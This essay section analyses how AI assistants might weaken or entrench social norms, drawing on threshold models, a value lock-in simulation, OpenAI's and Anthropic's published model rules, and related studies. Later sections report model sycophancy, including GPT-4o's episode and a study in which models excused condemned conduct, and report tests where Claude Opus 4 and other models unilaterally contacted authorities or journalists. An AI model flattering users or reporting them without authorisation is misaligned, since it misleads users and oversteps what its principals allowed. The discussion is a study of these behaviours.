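### Ten relatives and one threshold

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can depend on one person. It defines a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. Granovetter's example is a riot among 100 people, but ten relatives who dislike the rule against wine can illustrate the same point.

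Suppose the ten relatives' thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first relative announces at dinner that he keeps wine at home. The second was waiting for one person to admit it, and now she does too. That makes two, which is enough for the third, and eventually all ten have dissented.

Suppose the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1. The first relative would still make his announcement, but he would remain the only dissenter because nobody would have a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet a guest at both dinners would probably conclude that one family had given up the rule and the other was devoted to it. Granovetter warns that it is hazardous to infer what a group's members want from how the group behaves.

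Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make such outcomes less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In the second family, two people will each speak only after two others have. If one of them happens to speak after hearing only the first person, two people have spoken and everyone else follows. Real families may therefore be harder to silence than the example suggests.

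The relatives respond only to *open* dissent. Suppose each of the ten has an assistant that discreetly delivers wine. All of them now break the rule at home, but at the next family dinner each sees the other nine drinking water. This help can therefore make life easier for each relative while leaving in place a norm that none of them wants.

Discreet help might even preserve the norm. The cousin who felt a strain of 4.5 was ready to speak once one relative had. If a bottle at home eases her strain to 3.5, she will wait until two have spoken, the same change that stopped dissent at one person earlier. These numbers are invented, and her strain could rise instead if drinking in secret made her feel like a hypocrite. A reliably discreet assistant would also prevent accidental discoveries, such as an aunt noticing a bottle in the recycling and admitting that she has some too.

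Assistants that upheld the rule would probably do more to entrench it. If assistants reminded all ten relatives not to buy wine, each relative could reasonably conclude that the others still cared about the rule, even though none of them did.

This doesn't mean the user should speak first. The first person to speak bears most of the burden, while the relatives who follow get much of the benefit, so an assistant that pushed her to do it would sacrifice her interests to theirs. But if she brings up the rule, the assistant can ask whether she has a cousin she trusts enough to talk to. That conversation may be enough for a cousin whose threshold is 1.

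### When the norm is worth keeping

Every member of an on-call team may privately want to skip a turn, just as every relative may privately want wine. An assistant that looked only at private goals and norm weights could mistake the rota for another disliked norm. It would learn more by asking whether people want *everyone* to be free of the rule. The relatives would say yes, but the employee who dodges his turns would say no, because he wants his colleagues to keep answering the alarms. A no is a strong reason to keep the norm. A yes isn't conclusive, because even an arbitrary rule can have uses that the people who follow it don't notice.

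Useful norms often survive because people contribute if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr had 44 students play a game in which each could contribute to a shared project. They asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, whatever the others did.

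Suppose three members of a ten-person rota team skip every turn. The other seven keep all their turns in the first round, so the team covers 70 per cent. After that, they keep the same share of their turns as they believe the whole team kept in the previous round. If they know the true figure each time, they keep 70 per cent of their turns in the second round, and the team covers 49 per cent. Coverage then falls to 34 per cent in the third round, 24 per cent in the fourth and 17 per cent in the fifth.

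If the three hid their dodging perfectly, the seven would go on keeping every turn, unaware that they were bearing the burden of the arrangement, and the team would stay at 70 per cent. But free-riding on a rota is hard to hide, because somebody has to get up for the alarms and colleagues notice extra nights.

People also respond to what they suspect, which may be worse than the truth. If it becomes widely known that assistants will invent a work trip for anyone who wants to avoid a shift, every real trip will look doubtful. If the seven think that five people are dodging, when only three are, they will keep half their turns in the second round and the team will cover 35 per cent instead of 49.

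Secrecy therefore affects the two kinds of norm differently. It helps preserve the rule against wine, because each relative keeps believing that the others accept it. On the rota, it only delays the damage until colleagues become suspicious. If assistants were widely known to refuse to invent excuses, that could help the team more than any one friend's honesty, because all ten colleagues would have a reason to believe that one another's trips were real.

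### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Assistants might also change norms by changing what their users value. The model that Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published in July 2026 explores this. It represents a user's values as a list of numbers, *V*, and her assistant's estimate of them as *M*. *E* stands for the values that would benefit her most in her current environment, and *N* for the average values of the people she is connected to. At each step, *V* and *M* change as follows:

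change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*<sub>learn</sub>(*E* − *V*) + *w*<sub>soc</sub>(*N* − *V*) + random variation

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Experience draws her towards *E*, her acquaintances towards *N*, and her assistant towards *M*. Because the assistant builds *M* from what she valued in the past, it tends to slow changes in her values. The assistant updates its estimate at rate *λ*.

The paper calls *α* *alignment strength*, and acknowledges in a note that this use of the term may not be standard. *α* represents how strongly the assistant influences the user to keep her values by reflecting its estimate of them in conversation, not how well it carries out instructions.

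By default, the simulation has 1,000 users with 60 values each. Both *α* and *λ* are 0.1, and *w*<sub>learn</sub> and *w*<sub>soc</sub> are 0.05. If *E* moves in a constant direction by 0.002 per step, the average user always trails behind it by

(*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*<sub>learn</sub>) × 0.002

That is 0.04 with no influence from the assistant, 0.08 at the default setting and 0.24 when *α* is 0.5. But the gap between the user and her assistant's estimate is 0.02 in all three cases. In the model, users stop relying on an assistant when it misjudges their values, and with a gap of 0.02 there is a 99.8 per cent chance that they keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, in which the user and her assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

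They also simulate a sudden change in one run of 150 steps, where *E* jumps by 1.5 at step 30. Users with an *α* of 0.1 recover quickly, whereas users with an *α* of 0.5 remain far behind and keep using their assistants. The paper describes the second group as trapped and calls the general danger *value lock-in*.

The trap looks more permanent if the simulation ends early. With the default learning rates, the equations imply that by step 150 the average user has closed about 94 per cent of the gap if *α* is 0.1, and about 63 per cent if it is 0.5. The paper also proves that the basic model always converges. If all users face the same *E* and it stops moving, even strongly influenced users eventually catch up, so lock-in here is a long delay that becomes permanent only if circumstances keep changing.

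The delay is more worrying when people's values help shape their circumstances, as they do with social norms. In another version of the model, *E* also moves towards the population's average values. Users who are slow to change then slow the environment's change too, an effect the paper calls *double stagnation*. If *E* responds to users at a rate of 0.05 and assistants have no influence (*α* = 0), *E* changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. It changes at a third of that speed when *α* is 0.1 and a seventh when *α* is 0.5.

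These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real users. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, for example when people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. Those experiments support the assumption that assistants influence users, but not the more specific assumption that assistants hold users to their old values.

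The model also assumes that *E* is the right direction to move in. The paper concedes that some changes are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. This is a serious limitation for disliked norms, because the model counts a person who rejects her community's unjust rule as badly adapted and would count an assistant that helped her conform as benefiting her.

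The assistants in the model also learn their users' actual values, whereas a real assistant mostly sees behaviour. If it learned about the wine drinker from ten family dinners, it would conclude that she values abstinence and steer her towards it. Ross and Wang note that, according to Kuran's theory, people who express a false preference sometimes come to hold it. Assistants that learned from public behaviour could encourage this across a whole community, until most members sincerely supported a norm they had only pretended to accept.

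### Reporting what people privately think

The Saudi experiments suggest that when people misjudge one another's views, assistants could tell users how many others privately share theirs, instead of helping each user deviate from the norm in secret. Finding this out without exposing anyone would be difficult.

In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, the local surveyors had the men's names and telephone numbers but not their answers, while the researchers had the answers and only the last three digits of each number. For half of their national survey, the researchers used a *list experiment*. Each man said how many statements on a list he supported, without saying which, and only some of the lists included the statement about women working. If the average were 2.9 with that statement and 2.1 without it, for example, about 80 per cent of the men would support it, but no man would have revealed his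 own view. The actual result was also 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

This works much better for a country than for a small community. In a community of 200, 100 members would see each list. If their totals typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error would be roughly 28 percentage points either way. A result of 80 per cent could then mean anything from a bare majority to unanimity.

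Reports about small groups are also more likely to expose what individual members think. Suppose assistants report that four of a community's 30 members reject the rule, and then, after one woman leaves, that three of 29 do. Anyone who sees both reports can work out that she rejected it. A report that all 30 reject it would expose every member. A provider could reduce these risks by publishing figures only for large groups, rounding them and updating them rarely, but the wine drinker's family would then get no figure.

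Counting the private goals that assistants have already inferred, instead of running the survey, would use people's records for a purpose they hadn't agreed to. The errors in those inferences also wouldn't cancel out. The chatbot study by Yun, Su and Wang underestimated how much people valued tradition. If assistants shared that bias, they might report that 60 per cent of a community rejected a rule when only 40 per cent did. Adding a million users would make the figure more precise but wouldn't correct the bias. Since people follow a social norm on condition that they think others support it, the report could lead them to abandon a rule that most of them wanted.

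Accurate reports of private opinion can also do harm. Ross and Wang describe Donald Trump's first election victory as a signal that nativist and anti-feminist opinions were more common than people had supposed, which allowed those who had hidden such opinions to express them openly. A provider that published private opinion about every norm would embolden these people too. If it covered only some norms, it would be choosing which ones to weaken. A government could also use the reports to find where opposition was growing. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments turn to repression partly because they remember how quickly their predecessors lost support.

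The wording of the question also matters. A report that 80 per cent of a team would rather not be on call might be true and still destroy the rota. The team would learn something more useful if members were asked whether to abolish it.

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by using surveys that already exist. The Saudi survey company quoted a national poll to its applicants. If the wine drinker asks whether everyone else really minds, her assistant can look for a published survey and tell her who took part, when, and how much they resemble her relatives. If there isn't one, she and her relatives could hold a secret ballot, with an assistant to help word the question. They should agree beforehand to announce only whether a majority wants to keep the rule, because in a group of ten an exact count could reveal too much.

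## What developers prescribe and what assistants do

When one assistant serves thousands of homes and offices, its developer largely decides whether it favours users' private goals or community norms. Two leading developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules the *Model Spec* and issued a new version on 29 October 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. Both documents have rules about what a model may conclude from a user's history and what it may then do, but neither deals directly with users who publicly follow a norm they would rather not follow.

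### OpenAI's rule against deciding what someone really wants

OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take actions with larger consequences, so they need to understand people's intentions and values when people's instructions don't cover a situation. The new Spec has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes the first as the foundation of its approach, which it sums up as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

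That alone could support serving the private goal, but the Spec limits how far a model may go. According to the passage thezvi quotes in the blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

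This favours deferring to what the user would endorse on reflection, but only if the assistant asks her. It rules out adding a bottle of wine to her basket based only on a model's prediction that she would favour it on reflection.

The Spec also ranks instructions by authority, which gives inference a limited role. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put its own fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, then instructions from developers (businesses that build products on its models), and then instructions from users. Last came *guidelines*, which are weak defaults that context can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a default at the user's level. thezvi notes that the new version keeps this distinction.

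An inferred private goal can therefore change the tone of an answer or the order of a list, but it can't switch off a user-level default. One such default is to control and communicate the side effects of the model's actions. An extra night for a colleague should surely count as a side effect, so the employee on the rota can tell the assistant to book his trip anyway. But the assistant isn't allowed to conclude from four missed weeks that he doesn't want to hear about the clash. Until October 2026 the side-effects rule was at the top level, where no user could override it, and thezvi regrets the demotion.

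The new Spec has several pages on using what a model knows about a person. One example that thezvi reproduces comes close to the wine case. A user asks for chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant. She has never mentioned an allergy to the model, but it has access to an old order confirmation email in which she told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention what it found and ask whether to add a note to the order. Ignoring the email counts as a mistake. Adding the note without asking does too, because she gave that information to one restaurant and not to another, which is an application of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity.

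A model can use some inferences without asking first, as long as the user can see and correct them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers who has said before that she values predictable hours. The model may factor that preference into the comparison if it tells her it is doing so and lets her change it.

OpenAI has also added a default on following relevant social norms. Newsroom America reports it as part of care, alongside attending to the circumstances of people affected and doing reliable work. The most natural reading is that it covers the model's own conduct, such as how it words a condolence letter. On that reading, the default is close to the role standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. It supports the community less than it seems to, because it doesn't make the model responsible for whether a user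 keeps her family's rules.

### Anthropic's preference for judgement

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. Predictability matters to a user with a secret, though. If she is deciding whether to let an assistant read her restaurant bills, knowing that it will use good judgement doesn't tell her much about what it will do with them.

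The constitution defines helpfulness as care for people's deep interests and intentions, as opposed to pleasing them or naively following instructions. Claude is supposed to consider several things at once, and they favour different answers:

- A user's *immediate desires* are what she wants from this exchange, read neither too literally nor too liberally. This favours carrying out her request for wine and gives little support to acting on a wish she hasn't expressed.
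- Her *final goals* are the reasons behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. This supports a suggestion of wine more than a delivery.
- Her *autonomy* covers decisions about her own life and matters within her own purview. This favours her private goal whenever nobody else has a claim, and also protects her if she chooses to abstain.
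- Her *wellbeing* includes how her life goes in the long run. This favours reflective endorsement, and could count against a bottle for someone who is trying to stop drinking.

Anthropic's guidance explicitly allows Claude to let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then simply supply it. If she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should help her learn. Similarly, in the wine case, a user who has told Claude that she regrets her evenings with friends has given it a reason not to suggest wine.

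The two companies differ in emphasis. OpenAI worries mainly that a model will mistake its prediction for the user's decision, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to form a view of what is good for the user and let that view shape its help. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for the error that Yun and colleagues found, where a model underestimates how much someone values tradition. But Anthropic also tells Claude in its constitution to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, so Claude shouldn't overrule the wine drinker because of its own view.

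Anthropic is stricter about honesty. Claude should basically never lie to anyone, even to spare their feelings. This includes *non-principals*, people in a conversation whose instructions Claude doesn't follow, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should also be considerate towards them, though it doesn't represent their interests. The rule covers only Claude's own sincere assertions. When a user wants help with a lie of her own, Claude is supposed to weigh the harm in deciding whether to help.

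Anthropic also recognises that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. This is relevant to the worry about one assistant taking the same side in every office, and it is a reason for Claude not to campaign for or against a norm. It doesn't settle what Claude should do about a norm that most people privately dislike.

### The three cases under both sets of rules

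The documents mostly lead to similar answers in the three cases. Each cell gives the most likely reading, though some cells are not based on a clear rule.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| She orders wine for an evening alone | Order it | Order it |
| Her bills suggest that she would like some | Suggest or ask, but don't decide for her | Suggest if it seems welcome, but don't decide for her |
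| Her aunt asks the assistant about wine | Keep the confidence without lying | Keep the confidence without lying |
| She wants help writing a denial to her aunt | No clear rule | Weigh the harm |
| He wants a trip during his on-call week | Mention the clash, then follow his decision | Probably the same |
| He wants the assistant to send a false excuse | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| She asks whether her pay is low | Answer accurately | Answer accurately |

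OpenAI's allergy example helps less with an inferred wish for wine than it seems to. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the restaurant wouldn't otherwise hear about the allergy, and a severe reaction does 1,000 units of harm, asking prevents 10 units of expected harm and causes only 0.3. A bottle of wine is worth at most 1 unit, and asking about it on the family tablet does 0.7 units of harm. The allergy example shows that a model should ask when silence could be disastrous and nobody minds the question. In the wine case, silence risks little and the question could expose the drinker. thezvi similarly complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

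In another example, a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask her once to confirm the exception, and order the cake if she does. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because that order has nothing to do with her impulses.

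The same treatment would suit a user who has said, "I'm trying not to drink this year, so don't let me order any." The assistant would order a bottle as a present for her neighbour without asking, but would check once before ordering one for Friday evening. However, she may confirm the order ten seconds later on the same impulse that led her to ask for it. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly, at least by making an override take considerable effort. For instance, if she had requested it in advance, an assistant could hold the order until the next morning and let her make the final decision then.

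OpenAI's examples protect confidences well. In one, reported by Clubic, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the model plans his birthday around ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety in the invitation. In another, the model writes to a user's colleagues about changing restaurants and should mention only dietary restrictions, not her pregnancy. The wine drinker could expect the same discretion in a shopping list that her sister can see.

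Whether an assistant may help deny a secret is a separate question from whether it may keep one. If the aunt writes to the assistant, Anthropic's rule forbids it from answering that there is no wine in the house. If the niece asks Claude to draft "No, I haven't touched it in years" and sends it herself, Claude itself has made no false assertion, and the constitution leaves Claude to judge how much harm the lie would do.

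Another example that Clubic describes is closer to the rota case. A user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes an exception only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. "Find me a way out of Thursday night" is just as open-ended, and by the same reasoning it doesn't authorise the assistant to invent a conference. The assistant can help the employee propose a swap, and if no one accepts, it should tell him so.

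The case is harder when the excuse is true. If he books a real trip for his on-call week and asks the assistant to inform the team, the message can be accurate and his colleagues will still lose the same sleep. Under OpenAI's default on side effects, the assistant would raise the problem, but he can explicitly override that default. Anthropic would have Claude take the colleagues' interests into account but doesn't say how many lost nights should outweigh his wish for a free week. For a harm this small, both documents probably leave the decision to him once the assistant has told him about it.

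In the pay case, both developers support giving the employee published salary figures. OpenAI also says that a user who has called himself a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he asks for a partisan view. By the same rule, an employee who hints that the firm is cheating her should get the same salary comparison as anyone else, including the possibility that her pay is fair for her experience.

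Her employer could change this if it supplies the assistant. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so a workplace assistant told not to discuss pay would normally comply, though it should say explicitly when it can't fulfil a request. Anthropic also lets businesses restrict Claude, but wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. The employee's coworkers, who may never have agreed to the office norm, have no say in those instructions.

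Both documents omit some of the points on which the three answers differ. Neither gives a test for whether a norm restrains someone against her will or expresses something she values, and neither has an equivalent of *e*, the share of the norm's weight that she endorses. They also don't settle what to do when a user belongs to two communities with opposite rules.

### When models depart from their instructions

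OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. The gap can be large. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published specifications, notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy.

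The test closest to the wine case is *PACT*, which Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea published in June 2026. It makes a language model choose between a cultural norm and an individual's conflicting preference. The researchers also collected 4,098 judgements from 200 people in five countries, about 20 per person. This let them check whether models are unsure about the same conflicts as people are.

Models and people are mostly uncertain about different conflicts. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the best model's uncertainty therefore accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's (0.24 squared). An assistant that used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask would often ask about conflicts that people find easy and act confidently on ones they find hard.

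An average of 40 people per country is too few to represent a country's opinion, let alone that of a small community within it. Most of the models were also small, so the largest ones may do better. For inferred goals, the main limitation is that *PACT* states the preference. A model that reads "I enjoy wine" doesn't have to infer the user's taste from fifteen dinners. It can reasonably take the statement as a sign that she wants her taste to count, so it may choose wine only because she seems to have asked for it. Given only her restaurant bills, the same model might ignore them or treat them as a stated preference.

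### Taking the user's side

The GPT-4o episode was an extreme case of *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter users. Sycophancy is relevant to the rota because a user who has let his colleagues down may ask an assistant whether he did anything wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

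Human agreement with the writers is close to zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers the forum's readers had condemned. Some must have been close calls, and a second panel of readers would have disagreed with the first on a few, but that could hardly account for the half that models excused. The forum's readers also aren't the writer's own community, and a writer's relatives or colleagues might have judged her differently. The study therefore shows that models often excuse conduct that many outsiders condemn, but it doesn't measure whether models respect the norms of the user's own community.

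Agreeing with these writers doesn't serve their private goals either, at least if they asked sincerely. Someone who asks whether she was wrong is asking for a judgement, and an assistant that would side with her whatever she did can't give her a useful one.

Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments on how such answers affect people. Some participants read replies to an imagined dispute, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the answers more highly and were more inclined to use the model again.

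The same thing might happen to the employee on the rota. He tells the assistant that he missed another week because he badly needed the rest, and it replies that looking after himself was the right choice. He no longer feels he owes his colleagues anything, so he doesn't offer to take an extra turn. If he was wavering, the assistant has helped create the private goal it will later infer from his calendar.

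The developer would also benefit from his satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues used a model to show why maximising approval can lead a system to change what people approve of, and these participants liked the answers that left them less willing to make amends. If a developer trained an assistant on their ratings, it would give more answers like these. However, the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do soon after the conversation, and an employee who has to face his team the next morning might still apologise.

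### Assistants that report their users

At the opposite extreme, an assistant could side with a norm so strongly that it informed on its user. OpenAI's October 2025 rules forbid this by barring the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives some of the reasons. The company doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, and it doesn't want to adjudicate morality broadly. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, at least for now, to basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, since Claude's judgement isn't yet reliable enough.

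Developers have reason to specify how an assistant should respond to apparent wrongdoing. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to the authorities or to journalists when it came across apparent wrongdoing in tests, such as a company falsifying data from a drug trial. In these tests, the model had access to email and a command line and was instructed to act boldly. Later tests by other researchers found similar behaviour in models from several developers, though its frequency varied widely between models and depended heavily on the set-up. Models reported wrongdoing more often when urged to act morally, and less often when given more tools and a clearer routine for their ordinary work.

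The fraud in these scenarios could injure patients, which is far more serious than a glass of wine or a question about pay, so the scenarios are weak evidence that an assistant would tell an aunt what her niece drinks. They are also a poor match for the rota case, though an employer's assistant with access to staff email and a prompt about integrity would be in a similar position in some ways.

An ordinary assistant is more likely to expose its user through carelessness than through deliberate reporting. It might put "red wine, as usual" on a list that the whole family can read, or mention the employee's salary search in a summary for his manager. OpenAI's examples about Leo and the pregnant user address this kind of mistake, which tests of deliberate reporting don't measure.

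### Testing what an assistant does with an inference

*PACT* gives the model a preference, Cheng and colleagues gave it the user's own account of what she did, and the reporting tests supply documents that plainly show wrongdoing. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the person told the machine to cheat. None of these studies requires the assistant to infer a private goal from behaviour and then decide what to do about it. Studies of inference such as *Deep Value Benchmark* test whether a model can identify what someone values, but not what it does when a private goal inferred from something like a grocery order conflicts with a community's norms.

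A better test could use three invented users who had the same fifteen dinners but each wrote a different message the day after one of them. The first enjoyed the evening, the second complained about the toasts, and the third wished she had refused the wine. Each then asks the assistant to choose the drinks for a Friday alone. Researchers would record whether it leaves wine out, lists it among other drinks, asks her about it, adds a bottle or brings up the family's rule. An assistant that simply favours private goals would offer wine to all three women, while one that favours the norm would offer it to none. An assistant that paid attention to what each woman thought of her own choices would treat the first and the third differently.

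The researchers could repeat the test on a grocery account that the user's sister can read, which should make the assistant more discreet. They could also repeat it after the user has asked the assistant not to suggest alcohol. The assistant should then follow that request, whatever the dinners imply. For the rota, they could keep the employee's four missed weeks the same and vary only whether his colleagues had offered to cover them.

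The test would eventually need real users, because invented ones can't be glad or sorry about what the assistant did. Researchers would ask them a month later whether they still approved. Recruiting them would be awkward, because the most suitable participants are people who hide something from their community, and they would have to trust the researchers with both the secret and their restaurant bills.
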